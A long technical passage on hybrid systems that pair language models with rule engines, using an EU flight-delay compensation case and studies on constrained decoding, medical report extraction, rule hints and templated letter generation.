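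| Token | Model's probability | Allowed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| worn | 60% | no | 0% |
| hidden_defect | 20% | yes | 57% |
| wear | 15% | yes | 43% |
| all forbidden tokens except "worn" | 5% | no | 0% |

The allowed tokens add up to 35 percent, so "hidden_defect" rises from 20 percent to 0.20/0.35, or 57 percent. The answer is certain to fit the schema, but its most likely value is wrong, because the model had put most of its probability on a wording of the correct answer that the schema forbids. With "hidden_defect" as the origin, the rule on extraordinary circumstances would not apply, and the engine could not derive the 400 euros. Listing the permitted values in the prompt usually prevents this, because the model then puts its probability on "wear".

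The value "not_stated" is just as important. Without it, the decoder would force the model to make a specific claim about the fault or answer "other", even if the letter never mentioned a cause.

### Whether constrained decoding lowers accuracy

Several studies have found that models reason less well when they have to write in a strict format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, attribute most of the loss to differences in the prompt and the format, and only a little to blocking tokens. They argue that if the schema permits the correct answer, constrained decoding divides the probability of each of its tokens by a $Z$ of at most 1. The probability of the complete answer is the product of these probabilities, so it can't fall. In the example, the probability of "wear" rose from 15 to 43 percent.

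The proof assumes that an answer in the wrong form counts as wrong. "Worn" would therefore be an error, although a simple program could convert it to "wear". With such a program, the unconstrained model in the example would be right 75 percent of the time, so the proof does not show that constrained decoding is always better than generating free text and then converting it.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested open models. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of several names. With the same prompt and format, constrained decoding consistently gave better results. For example, it raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B from 86.8 to 89.9 percent. Most of the improvement came from limiting the content of the answer, for instance to exactly four letters for four names, which improved results by up to 17.4 percent. Forcing the model to reason inside a structured field was riskier. Qwen3.5-4B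 scored 71.6 percent that way and 86.9 percent when it reasoned in ordinary text first, although two of the six models compared did better with the structured field.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) found a much larger loss with very small models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. All the entries were valid both when only the prompt described the format and when a schema enforced it, but the share that were correct fell from 91.5 percent with the prompt alone to 48.0 percent with the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. For example, a request for a 30-minute meeting became a 180-minute entry, which any calendar program would accept.

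Blocking invalid tokens is unlikely to explain this difference by itself. The free answers were already valid, so a decoder that allowed exactly those answers would have had almost nothing to block. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the wording of the prompt or a field order imposed by the decoder. Ray's result is still a good reason to test the whole setup, because an office that checked only whether entries were valid would not have noticed the difference between 91.5 and 48.0 percent.

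Ray recommends letting the model reason freely and applying the schema only to the final answer, which also fits the results of Nguyen and colleagues. Constrained decoding can take longer as well. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), small models took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long on school arithmetic with constrained decoding as with a plain prompt, though there was no such delay on a second set of problems. The delay hardly matters when extracting a few short fields from a two-page letter.

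### Prostate scan reports with and without rules

*Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* (*Communications Medicine*, 2025), a study from Bern, provides the clearest comparison of extraction by a model alone and by a hybrid. In the hybrid, GPT-4 proposed facts from free-text reports and a rule-based expert system checked them against medical rules. The test used 206 consecutive reports on prostate cancer scans. The system extracted 26 values from each report, 5,356 in all, and used them to determine whether the patient was eligible for a study, whether the cancer had returned, and the patient's level of PSA, a blood protein that doctors use to monitor the disease.

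The researchers scored answers to the two yes-or-no questions with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the system's selected reports that it should have selected, and recall is the share of the reports it should have selected that it did select.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Question | GPT-4 alone | Physicians | Hybrid |
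|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the study (F1) | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancer has returned (F1) | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSA level correct | 96.6% | 98.1% | 100% |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.63 would mean that 37 percent of the patients GPT-4 selected did not belong in the study and that it missed 37 percent of those who did. The gap was small for PSA levels. If the percentages cover all 206 reports, GPT-4 made seven errors, the physicians made four and the hybrid made none.

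GPT-4 was nearly as good as the hybrid at copying a number but far worse at deciding who was eligible for the study. Eligibility usually depends on several criteria, so the rules probably helped more with deciding than with reading. That would match the results on long protocols, where a model alone also failed when it had to apply many conditions.

The perfect scores may overstate accuracy, since a system with a true error rate of about 1.5 percent could still make no errors in 206 reports. A blinded adjudicator reviewed only cases where a system and the physicians disagreed, so an error that both made would have gone unnoticed. The researchers also planted two reports that still contained identifying patient details, and the hybrid stopped both before any data left the hospital. Two reports are too few to estimate how reliable this filter is, but such a filter is easy to add.

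### How newer models read similar reports

GPT-4 came out in 2023, so a current model alone would presumably do better than 0.63. Three studies from 2026 give an idea of how much better. They used similar scan reports but had models assign a stage under PROMISE, which classifies prostate cancer by the local tumour (T), pelvic lymph nodes (N) and distant metastases (M). None tested a hybrid, so the comparison with Bern is indirect.

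Speicher, Demirkol and colleagues (2026), in *Automated PROMISE V2 Scoring from PSMA PET/CT Reports Using Large Language Models*, gave five models 126 reports from a hospital in Saarland, Germany. A prompt of about 250 words outlined the scheme, and one of about 2,000 words set out its rules in detail. A result counted as correct only if T, N and M were all right:

| Model | Short prompt | Long prompt |
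|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 86.5% |
| Grok 4 | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.5% | 80.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2% | 74.6% |

Even with the rules in the prompt, the best model got about one report in seven wrong. The reports were easier than usual, because the researchers had left out 52 with ambiguous findings. But the experts who set the correct answers had looked at the scans as well as the text, so some of the models' errors may concern details that the reports did not contain.

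In another test, missing details caused most of the problems. *Can chatGPT-4o reliably standardize PSMA PET/CT and PET/MRI reports* (Hinterberger, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) tested an older model, ChatGPT-4o, on 108 reports from Mannheim. For the 71 reports on PET/CT scans, the model got M right in 95.7 percent of cases, N in 85.9 percent and T in only 57.7 percent. In 17 cases the report only implied whether the prostate had one tumour site or several. Two human readers also agreed only weakly on T, with a kappa of 0.42 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). In five cases, though, the model invented information.

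A small model made more basic errors. In *LLM-powered prostate cancer staging from PSMA-PET/CT reports using PROMISE v2*, Spitzl, Mergen and colleagues (2026) ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model inside a Munich hospital on 1,696 reports. With the best prompt for each category, it got T right in 65 percent of reports, N in 79 percent and M in 84 percent. It sometimes failed to recognise the German abbreviation for lumbar vertebrae as part of the skeleton, and once reported affected lymph nodes although the text gave "none". Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered its accuracy on T to 30 percent, apparently because it copied features of the examples instead of following the scheme.

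These results suggest that newer models would close much, but not all, of the gap in the Bern study. A better model can learn abbreviations and follow a long prompt more closely, but it can't recover a detail the radiologist left out. The right answer in that case is "not stated".

All three groups asked the models for the finished stage, so the models had to find the facts and apply the staging scheme in one step. A hybrid would ask the model for the findings, such as whether the tumour has reached the seminal vesicles, and let rules assign the stage. The advice office should likewise ask the model for the arrival times, not for the answer to "Is this a long delay?"

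### Rules first for tidy documents

Rules can also do some of the extraction. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, studied 2,923 reports from Heidelberg and its region on scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists had filled in a template with 14 fields, but they could edit the text afterwards. A rule-based extractor accepted a field only if its text exactly matched a permitted value and did not contradict other fields. It marked 769 of the 40,922 entries as invalid, for instance because someone had added a comment.

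The hybrid kept every entry that the extractor accepted and sent only the invalid ones to a language model. Since 420 reports contained at least one invalid entry, the other 2,503 needed no model call, a saving of 85.6 percent. Fink and colleagues compared this design with rules alone, with 22 models reading every report, and with eight radiologists:

| Method | F1 | Correct fields | Time for all reports |
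|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% | almost none |
| Radiologists | 0.92 | 99.5% | 32.2 hours |
| Best models alone (Falcon3-10b, GPT-4.1-mini) | 0.98 | 99.4 to 99.5% | 6.7 hours (median of all 22 models) |
| Rules first, then a model (median) | 0.99 | 99.8% | 1.0 hour |

The hybrid's lead comes partly from how the reference answers were made. Two radiologists corrected the entries that the extractor had marked as invalid and left the entries it had accepted, about 98 percent of the total, unchanged. The extractor and the hybrid were therefore correct by definition on the accepted entries. If the extractor had misread one of these and a language model had read it correctly, the model's answer would have been marked wrong.

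Fink and colleagues checked for undiscovered errors by auditing 400 accepted entries, and found none made by the extractor. That result is compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.75 percent, or about 300 errors among the 40,007 accepted entries, so it can't confirm that the hybrid's real error rate is as low as the measured rate of about 0.2 percent. The audit also covered only reports in which every entry was valid, and hidden errors are more likely in the 420 reports whose text someone had edited.

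The saving in time and model calls, which does not depend on the reference answers, is the stronger result. The accuracy figures show that a model can repair most of what the rules can't read. Of the 647 invalid entries that the radiologists could correct, the typical open model got 88.1 percent right. The most common remaining error was choosing a value when the text did not settle it, which a good schema should discourage.

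Rules will work on few of the advice office's documents, because passengers write in their own words. If one airline sends hundreds of letters from the same template, a rule could pick out the two arrival times and leave only unusual letters to the model. Someone would have to update that rule whenever the airline changed its template.

### How errors add up across fields

If a model gets each field right with probability $p$, and errors in different fields are independent, the chance that all $n$ fields of a case are right is $p^n$. For the 26 values in each Bern report, a model that is right 99 percent of the time would get

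$$0.99^{26} \approx 0.77$$

so almost one report in four would contain an error. To get all 26 values right in 95 percent of reports, the model would need to be right on 99.8 percent of values. The flight case is easier. It has six values to extract (two airports, two arrival times, the cause and the origin of the fault), and at 99 percent each, all six are right in about 94 percent of cases.

Errors are rarely independent, because a confusing document tends to cause several at once, so the share of faultless cases is higher than the formula predicts. In the PROMISE results, the best scores that any of the five models reached with the long prompt were 92.1 percent for T, 96.0 percent for N and 95.2 percent for M. Even a model that achieved all three would get only 84.2 percent of reports completely right if its errors were independent. Gemini 3 Flash got 86.5 percent completely right, so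 its errors must have clustered to some extent. With 26 fields at 99 percent accuracy each, the share of faultless cases must lie between 74 percent, if no two errors fall in the same report, and 99 percent, if every report with an error has all 26 fields wrong.

An extraction error matters only if it changes the conclusion. If the model read the arrival time as 17:55 instead of 17:50, the rules would calculate a delay of 225 minutes, and the airline would still owe 400 euros. An office that tests its extraction should therefore count wrong decisions as well as wrong fields.

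### Second readers and conflicts

To catch a wrong value that comes with a genuine quote, the office can have a second model read the document, or run the same model again. Handschuh and colleagues use rules to compare the answers. If the readings agree, a rule accepts the value. With three or more readings, a rule may accept a majority and record the count. If there is no majority, the field is marked unclear and goes to a person.

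Suppose two readers each get 1 percent of fields wrong, independently of each other. Both would be wrong about the same field only once in 10,000 fields. However, with 26 fields per case, at least one reader would make an error in about 41 percent of cases, and a person would have to look at nearly all of these. With the six values of the flight case, the share would be about 11 percent. In practice, two models often misread the same unclear sentence, so there would be fewer conflicts and more shared errors than this calculation suggests.

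The engine can derive the result once for each competing value, so that a person has to resolve only the conflicts that change the result. If one reader reports 17:50 and the other 17:55, both times lead to 400 euros, so the office can settle the claim and record the difference.

### A genuine quote in the wrong field

For the flight case, the model reads the email and the letter and returns these values:

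| Field | Value | Quote | Verdict of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| departure airport | Vienna | "my flight from Vienna to Lisbon" | accepted |
| arrival airport | Lisbon | "my flight from Vienna to Lisbon" | accepted |
| scheduled arrival | 12 November, 14:10 | "scheduled to arrive on 12 November at 14:10" | accepted |
| actual arrival | 12 November, 17:50 | "arrived at 17:50" | accepted |
| cause | technical_fault | "The delay was caused by a technical fault" | accepted |
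| fault_origin | wear | "Our mechanics had to replace a worn hydraulic pump" | accepted |
| extraordinary | true | "This was an extraordinary circumstance" | rejected as a fact, stored as the airline's claim |

The rules accept the airline's statement that the pump was worn because it weakens the airline's own defence. The model should not have extracted "extraordinary = true" as a fact, but the mistake does no harm because the rules reject it.

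Suppose the letter also contained the sentence "The aircraft left the gate in Vienna 2 hours 50 minutes late." The plane then waited another 50 minutes for permission to take off, which explains the longer delay in Lisbon. If "delay_min" were itself a field in the schema, the model could return 170 minutes and quote this sentence. This answer would pass every check because the quote is genuine, the value matches it, 170 is a valid number, and an airline's letter can establish a delay. But 170 minutes is the delay at departure, and the rules use the delay at arrival. Because 170 is below 180, the engine would reject a valid claim.

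Asking for the two arrival times removes most of this danger, since "2 hours 50 minutes" does not fit a field for a time of day. A separate field for the departure delay also helps, because it gives the model a proper place for the figure. The office can then add a rule that compares the delay with the passenger's account:

```
rule delay_conflict
  if   delay_min from the letter
  and  delay_min from the email
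  and  the two differ by more than 30 minutes
  then delay_min = unknown, ask a staff member
```

The passenger's "nearly four hours late" becomes about 240 minutes, a figure the office uses only for this comparison. A delay of 170 minutes differs from that figure by 70, so the rule would stop the claim before the engine rejected it. The correct delay of 220 minutes differs by only 20, so the engine keeps it, calculates the distance between the airports and has all six fields its rules need.

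## Using rules to choose what the model is asked and told

The office sent prompts to a language model to fill the six fields of the flight case, and an engineer had to choose what each prompt contained. Rules can shape a prompt in four ways, each leaving the model less freedom than the last. The prompt can contain the whole rule text, only the rules that fit the case, or conclusions the engine has already reached. In the fourth, the engine selects every question and determines what comes next.

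### The whole rule text as instructions

The simplest prompt contains all four rules:

```
Apply these rules to the email and the letter below.
1. Both airports in the EU and over 1,500 km: the band is medium.
2. 180 minutes late or more at arrival: the delay is long.
3. A technical fault that comes from wear or poor maintenance
   is not extraordinary.
4. Medium band, long delay, nothing extraordinary: 400 euros.
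How much does the airline owe? If a fact is missing, answer "unknown".
```

The model can ignore any of these lines. For a flight exactly 180 minutes late, it might apply the wording "exceeding three hours" from articles about the revised regulation in its training data. It may also skip a rule, which becomes more likely as the list grows.

Handschuh and colleagues call a policy that exists only as sentences in a prompt a "prose policy" and list it as a design failure. They argue that nobody can test such a policy or tell from an answer which sentence the model followed. The first point goes a little too far, because an office can run test cases through a prompt, although it can't test one sentence separately from the rest. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues also observe that models struggle to follow complex company policies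 reliably, so they turn the policy documents into code that checks each action before the model carries it out.

### Financial policies in an agent's prompt

In *VERAFI*, Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025) of Amazon Web Services measured how much rules in a prompt add to a system that answers questions about company accounts. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a calculator, a Python environment and web search. They also had more than 80 accounting rules, which a language model had helped translate into formal logic. Each rule had a plain English version, such as "returnOnAssets is equal to netIncome / averageTotalAssets".

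The prompt listed rules and told the model to check its calculations against them. No solver enforced the rules, and Akinfaderin and Subramanian describe them as "soft constraints". Another language model graded the answers:

| System | Factually correct | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Document search | 33.3% | 53.6% |
| Document search, with a second model ranking the passages | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| The same, plus tools and web search | 90.4% | 96.4% |
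| The same, plus rules in the prompt | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The tools and web search account for 38 of the 42.3 points between the second row and the last, and the rules account for the other 4.3. The gain from the rules may be due to chance. Akinfaderin and Subramanian do not give the number of questions, but their recall scores for document search are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests 21 questions. One question would then count for 4.8 points, more than the gain from the rules. A score of 94.7 percent is also impossible with 21 questions but matches 18 correct answers out of 19, so the last two systems may not have answered exactly the same questions.

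The two prompts also differed in more than the rules. For instance, the one without rules told the model to use "ONLY" the provided documents, while the one with rules asked for a concise, professional analysis, a style the grading model may have scored higher. A fair test would change only the rules and would need several hundred questions to confirm a gain of this size.

Such rules can still prevent errors. "Return on assets", for example, has several definitions, and a rule can specify which one to use. But the program takes rules from the top of the file up to a limit, whatever the question is about, and tells the model only how many others exist. When a question is about return on assets, the model receives the relevant rule only if it is near the top of the file.

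### Only the rules that fit the case

An engine can make a better selection. Suppose the advice office's rule base has grown to 60 rules, including some on cancellations, meals and missed connections. The engine discards every rule with a condition it knows to be false. For example, a rule for flights over 3,500 km drops out once the engine knows the distance. If the origin of the fault is still open, the prompt might be:

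```
The flight was 220 minutes late and falls into the medium band.
The airline owes 400 euros unless the cause was extraordinary.
These rules may apply:
- A fault that comes from wear or poor maintenance is not extraordinary.
- A hidden manufacturing defect may be extraordinary.
Read the letter below. How much does the airline owe?
```

Handschuh and colleagues recommend including rules that nearly apply as well as those that do. Without the line on hidden defects, the model might treat every technical fault as wear.

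The shorter prompt should improve accuracy, since Zhou and colleagues found that irrelevant rules made models less accurate. But the model can still misapply the rules it receives or rely instead on what it learned about the law in training.

Selecting rules also adds a risk because the selection depends on facts that a model extracted earlier. If that model wrongly extracted bad weather as the cause, the engine would drop both rules on technical faults, and the next model would be unlikely to detect the error. The office should select rules only by facts it has checked well, such as the distance, and keep both sets of rules when the cause is in doubt.

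The St. Gallen group's engine, FrameX, selects stored facts in a similar way. Rules mark the statements that a step may use, and the host sends exactly those to the model and records their identifiers. If more statements are marked than the limit (32 by default), the call fails rather than silently leaving some out. In the group's example program, the model must cite the identifiers of the statements it used, and a rule rejects any reply that cites something the host did not send.

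### Conclusions as hints

The engine can also give the model its conclusions and let the model decide whether to accept them:

```
You answered that the airline owes nothing.
A rule engine has checked your answer. Its suggestions may be wrong.
- The delay is 220 minutes, because of the sentence "arrived at 17:50".
- The fault came from wear, so it is not extraordinary.
- The airline owes 400 euros.
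Accept or reject each suggestion, then answer again.
```

The model can ignore all three suggestions. *Can Rule-Based Insights Enhance LLMs for Radiology Report Classification?* (Fytas, Breger and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of this design on chest X-ray reports. Its labelling program, RadPert, marks each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. A neural network first identifies the body parts and observations in a report and how they relate. Handwritten rules then match patterns in the result. Under one rule, for instance, "normal heart size" means that the heart is not enlarged.

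In RadPrompt, the second part of the method, a language model first labels the report on its own. A second prompt then lists where RadPert's labels match the model's and where they differ. If RadPert detected a finding that the model labelled differently, the prompt quotes the sentence in the report that led to RadPert's label. It also warns that RadPert's suggestions may be wrong and instructs the model to accept or reject them.

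The main test used 687 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a US collection. The scores are F1, averaged over the 13 findings:

| Model | Model alone | Model with hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.609 | 0.736 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.664 | 0.761 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.674 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.773 | 0.789 |

Without a language model, RadPert's rules scored about 0.779, higher than Llama 2 or Gemini scored with hints. (Fytas and colleagues report 0.757 for RadPert, but that lies outside their own confidence interval, and the 13 separate scores average 0.779.)

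GPT-4 Turbo with hints scored 2.1 percent higher than GPT-4 Turbo alone and 1.4 percent higher than the rules alone. The evidence that it beat both is weak. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 0.3 to 4.1 percent for the gain over GPT-4 Turbo and −0.5 to 3.2 percent for the gain over the rules. If common findings count for more in the average, the gain over the rules becomes clear, but the gain over GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance.

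The other three models improved mostly because the hints corrected one frequent mistake, labelling a finding "absent" when the report did not mention it. This again confuses "false" with "unknown". With hints, Claude 3 Sonnet's F1 for absent findings rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while its F1 for present findings stayed at 0.84. These models needed the reminder even though the first prompt had already explained the difference. A current model probably wouldn't need it, so the same hints would correct far fewer errors.

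### When a hint makes a correct answer wrong

A hint can repair a wrong answer or spoil a correct one. Let $m$ be the share of cases the model gets right alone and $r$ the share the rules get right, and assume that their errors are independent. If the model accepts a correct hint with probability $a$ and gives in to a wrong one with probability $b$, its accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = a\,(1-m)\,r - b\,m\,(1-r)$$

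Hints from a rule base that help a weaker model can make a stronger one less accurate. Suppose the model is right in 90 percent of cases and the rules in 85 percent. Hints could then correct the model's answer in up to 8.5 percent of all cases and make it wrong in up to 13.5 percent. They raise accuracy only if the model is at least 1.6 times as likely to accept a correct hint as it is to accept a wrong one. If the model alone is right in 98 percent of cases, it has to be at least 8.6 times as likely.

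RadPrompt shows signs of this. For collapsed lung tissue, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.864 alone, above RadPert's 0.782, but the hints lowered its score to 0.830. They also lowered its score for fluid in the lungs from 0.837 to 0.811.

In a second test, on 650 reports from hospitals in Cambridge, England, the hints did much more harm on one label, which covers diseases of the lining of the lungs other than fluid around them. Privacy rules limited this test to Llama 2, which could run locally. Radiologists had explicitly ruled out these diseases in 158 reports, and RadPert missed nearly all of those statements, scoring 0.08. Llama 2 scored about 0.56 alone and 0.11 with RadPert's hints, despite the warning that suggestions may be wrong. Averaged over all 13 findings, the hints still raised Llama 2's score to 0.668, but the rules alone scored 0.726.

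Newer models also follow bad advice. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *XYEval*, added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six existing tests. It usually took the form "I think the issue is in...", and the task could still be solved by ignoring it. The table gives scores without and with the suggestion:

| Task | GPT 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 89.1 → 68.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 91.4 → 67.2 |
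| Repairing software | 80.5 → 64.0 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 79.8 → 71.4 |
| Finding and using tools | 77.8 → 61.8 | 80.0 → 75.2 | 66.9 → 55.0 |
| Difficult exam questions | 45.4 → 38.2 | 45.5 → 41.6 | 51.8 → 48.5 |

The largest drop was from 67.4 to 36.0, for Gemini 3.1 Pro on command-line tasks. In one case, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose slightly on a harder programming test. An instruction to watch for misguided suggestions helped only partly.

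These suggestions came from users, and a model might follow a rule engine's suggestions more or less often than a person's. Every suggestion was also deliberately wrong, so the test estimates how often a model accepts a wrong hint, not the net effect of hints that are mostly right. GPT 5.5 lost about 23 percent of its score in customer service. With $b$ = 0.23, a model that is right in 90 percent of cases would still gain from the rules in the example if it accepted a little over a third of the correct hints. A model that is right in 98 percent would lose about 3.4 points and gain only 1.7 even if it accepted every correct hint.

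A true hint can still lead a model to a wrong answer. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines 100 cases in which a hint made a model change a correct answer about an image to a wrong one. Most often, the hint directed the model to something conspicuous but irrelevant. Only six hints contained invented details. In the flight case, a true statement that the airline also owed the passenger a meal could distract a model in the same way.

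Hints make the most sense when the rules and the model both extract information from the same text, as in RadPert, and either may be wrong. The advice office could use hints to compare two readings of an arrival time. But once the facts are settled, the four rules define what the airline owes. If the model could reject the 400 euros, the office would lose the guarantee it built the engine to provide. When the model and the rules disagree, a staff member should recheck the extracted facts.

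### A rule engine that chooses every question

Suppose the passenger had contacted the office by chat, without a letter from the airline. The engine could then run the conversation:

1. It works backwards from "compensation = ?" and finds a field it still needs, such as the actual arrival time.
2. A rule requests a question about that field, and a language model phrases it.
3. The passenger answers.
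4. In a second model call, a judge decides whether the answer meets one criterion and gives a reason.
5. Rules read the verdict and accept the answer, repeat the question, follow another branch or hand the conversation to a person.

The prompt for step 2 is short:

```
Ask the passenger this one question in a friendly sentence:
at what time did the first aircraft door open in Lisbon?
Do not ask about anything else or comment on the claim.
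```

If the passenger replies, "We landed at half past five", the judge compares this with the criterion "Does the answer give the time at which a door opened?" It returns "not answered", because landing is a different event. The model asks again and uses the judge's reason to explain what is missing. The passenger gives 17:50, and the engine moves on to the cause of the delay. If the passenger doesn't know the cause, the engine stops after a fixed number of attempts and derives a question for the airline.

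Handschuh and colleagues recorded a similar exchange in a program for university admissions. The model asked which Master's programme the applicant meant, and the applicant answered only "the Master". The judge rejected this because it named neither of the two programmes. The rules never choose the next branch from an unanswered question, so the model asked again. After two failed attempts, the rules would have passed the applicant to an admissions officer.

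In this design, the model can't skip a question, change the order or decide the claim. It can still ignore the exact wording. For example, it might replace the question about the door with the friendlier "When did you arrive?" and get the landing time as the answer. When a single word matters, it is safer to have FrameX show the question exactly as written, without a model. The judge can also accept an answer it should reject. The design also needs more model calls. With two calls per attempt and up to three attempts per question, six questions take between 12 and 36 calls, not counting repairs to badly formatted replies.

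### Why a judge should not answer "yes"

The judge's "yes" or "no" verdict on whether an answer meets the criterion can be confused with a "yes" or "no" in the answer itself. Suppose the question is "Did the airline tell you what caused the delay?" and the passenger writes, "No, they told us nothing." This answers the question, so the correct verdict is "yes". But a judge may return "no" because that is what the passenger wrote, and the system will repeat the question. Even if the judge correctly returns "yes", an engineer could write a rule that takes it to mean that the airline gave a cause.

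Handschuh and colleagues therefore use the labels "answered", "not answered" and "unclear", which are hard to mistake for the passenger's own words. The system has a separate field for what the passenger reported. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that judge counselling conversations, uses the labels "met", "violated" and "not applicable". The prompt tells the judge to use only evidence from the conversation and not to let the verdict on one item affect another.

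In one version of that prompt, the model must give a one-sentence reason before each verdict. A model generates text from left to right, so the verdict can depend on the stated reason only if the reason comes first. A reason given afterward may only justify the verdict. The two can disagree in either order, and Handschuh and colleagues warn of verdicts that contradict the reasons given for them.

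### Salesforce's Agent Script

Salesforce, a large US business software company, sells a product based on the same division of work. Winkelmeyer (2025) introduced its language, Agent Script, as a pilot in October 2025, with a public test version planned for November. According to Salesforce's *Get Started with Agent Script*, developers write fixed logic after "->" and text for the model after "|". The program assembles each prompt from stored variables, conditions and the state of the conversation. According to Salesforce (2026), the model receives only what matters at that moment, whereas longer prompts with more instructions can make its behaviour less predictable.

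Salesforce writes in its guide for software architects that the model in its earlier design made every decision during the conversation, including which action to take, so nothing guaranteed a particular path. The company considers this acceptable for many conversations but not for loan approvals or patient triage. Kharrat, a product director at Salesforce, lists six levels of control, from an agent without instructions to Agent Script.

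Not every Agent Script program is rule-steered, though, because a developer can either fix the move from one topic to the next or offer it to the model as an optional tool. If the advice office made the move from "arrival time" to "decision" a tool, the model could skip the question about the cause. These documents also come from the company selling the product, so they are evidence that companies use the design, but not that it works better. The St. Gallen tests on long protocols provide better evidence.

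### Expert systems as a source of training examples

Rules can also influence a model before anyone writes a prompt, because a developer can train the model further on labelled examples that a rule engine produces. *Using expert systems to improve large language models for HACCP compliance decisions* (2025), a master's thesis at the University of Pisa, does this for HACCP, a standard method of controlling hazards in food preparation. It trains Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, on examples that an expert system generates from a decision tree. The thesis compares the trained model with the original on prepared cases, but its public abstract gives no results, and the full text is closed until 2095.

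Handschuh and colleagues propose a similar method. Rules label each generated case with the decision and every missing requirement, then grade the model's answers. They have prepared 144 university admission cases but have not yet run a model on them.

For flight claims, a program could pick a distance, a delay and a cause at random, use the engine to calculate the sum owed, and have a language model write a matching letter. This would cheaply give the office thousands of examples, including rare ones such as a delay of exactly 180 minutes. A small model running on the office's own computers might learn from them to handle such claims well.

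However, training gives the office less control than any of the four kinds of prompt. Nobody can read or correct an individual rule in the trained network, and the model can still break the rules. It also learns any mistake in the rule base, and test cases generated from the same rules won't reveal the mistake. When the threshold changes on 23 October 2027, the office can add a dated rule to the engine in minutes, but to update the model it would have to generate new examples and retrain it. Handschuh and colleagues therefore keep the rules running after training, as an independent check on the model's answers.

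## Writing a report from the rules' conclusions

The engine can now derive the 400 euros, but it outputs a proof trace with lines such as "band = medium", which the passenger wouldn't understand. The office still has to turn the trace into a letter that states and explains the decision. Programs wrote texts of this kind long before language models existed. *Building Natural Language Generation Systems* (Reiter, 1996) names business letters and weather reports among the most common uses of such programs.

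### Six steps from data to text

Reiter and Dale (1997), in *Building applied natural language generation systems*, divided the work into six tasks, and the overview *Natural Language Generation* (2025) still lists much the same ones. A hybrid system can leave the choice and order of the content to rules and most of the wording to a language model:

| Step | Choice in the flight letter | Made by |
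|---|---|---|
| Content determination | include the sum, the reasons, the airline's refusal and the voucher | rules |
| Document structuring | put the decision before the reasons | rules |
| Aggregation | give the delay and the distance in one sentence or two | model |
| Lexicalisation | "owes you" or "has to pay you" | model, except for legal terms |
| Referring expressions | "the airline" or "it" | model |
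| Realisation | grammar, word endings and punctuation | model |

Legal terms are an exception because a synonym can change the meaning. If the model replaced "compensation" with "refund", the passenger might expect to get the ticket price back, which is a separate right.

Rules can choose the content because the office knows in advance what a passenger needs to hear. For example:

```
rule state_refusal
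  if   compensation_eur > 0
  and  airline_position = refuses_to_pay
  then the letter must state the refusal
```

IDAS, a 1990s program described in *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation*, is an early example of this division of work. Its designers used rules to choose the content because they expected experts in the field to find such rules easy to write.

A model that chooses the content itself may include too much. In *Using Large Language Models To Translate Machine Results To Human Results* (2025), readers recognised GPT-4's radiology reports mainly by their detail. The model described normal anatomy in full, while radiologists usually keep that part brief. Some readers liked the thoroughness, especially for teaching, but a passenger would have to search a long letter for the 400 euros. If the office asked for a shorter letter, the model would also choose what to cut.

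### Four ways to write the decision

The office can give the model more or less freedom over the wording:

| Method | Sample sentence | An error it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | "Your flight arrived 220 minutes late. The airline owes you 400 euros." | "The airline owes you 0 euros." |
| Template reworded by a model | "You reached Lisbon 3 hours 40 minutes late, so the airline has to pay you 400 euros." | "You may be entitled to up to 400 euros." |
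| Model writes around a placeholder | "For this delay, the airline owes you [SUM] in compensation." | "The airline has offered you [SUM]." |
| Free writing from a list of facts | "Worn parts are the airline's own responsibility, so it has to pay you 400 euros." | "The airline has to pay you 400 euros within 14 days." |

A fixed template is a text with gaps that a program fills. A lawyer can approve it once, and one correction fixes every later letter. It fails in situations its writer did not foresee, such as a rejected claim for which it prints "0 euros". The number of templates also grows quickly if each covers a whole letter. With three possible results, four causes and an optional voucher, the office would need 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 templates. If it writes one template per sentence, it needs 3 + 4 + 1 = 8. Handschuh and colleagues prefer templates to a language model wherever the audience and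 the wording are known.

In the second method, the program fills in the template and a model makes the result friendlier. Because the model starts from a correct text, it is unlikely to add anything, but it can change the meaning. For example, it might write "You may be entitled to up to 400 euros", a common phrase in consumer advice. The number is right, but the wording presents a firm decision as a possibility.

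A placeholder keeps the value hidden from the model. In the St. Gallen design, the model receives only a description, such as "the amount the airline owes", and returns the words that go before and after the value. A rule rejects the reply if either part contains a digit, so that no invented number can appear beside the real one. Otherwise, the rule joins the two parts around the real value, in this case "400 euros".

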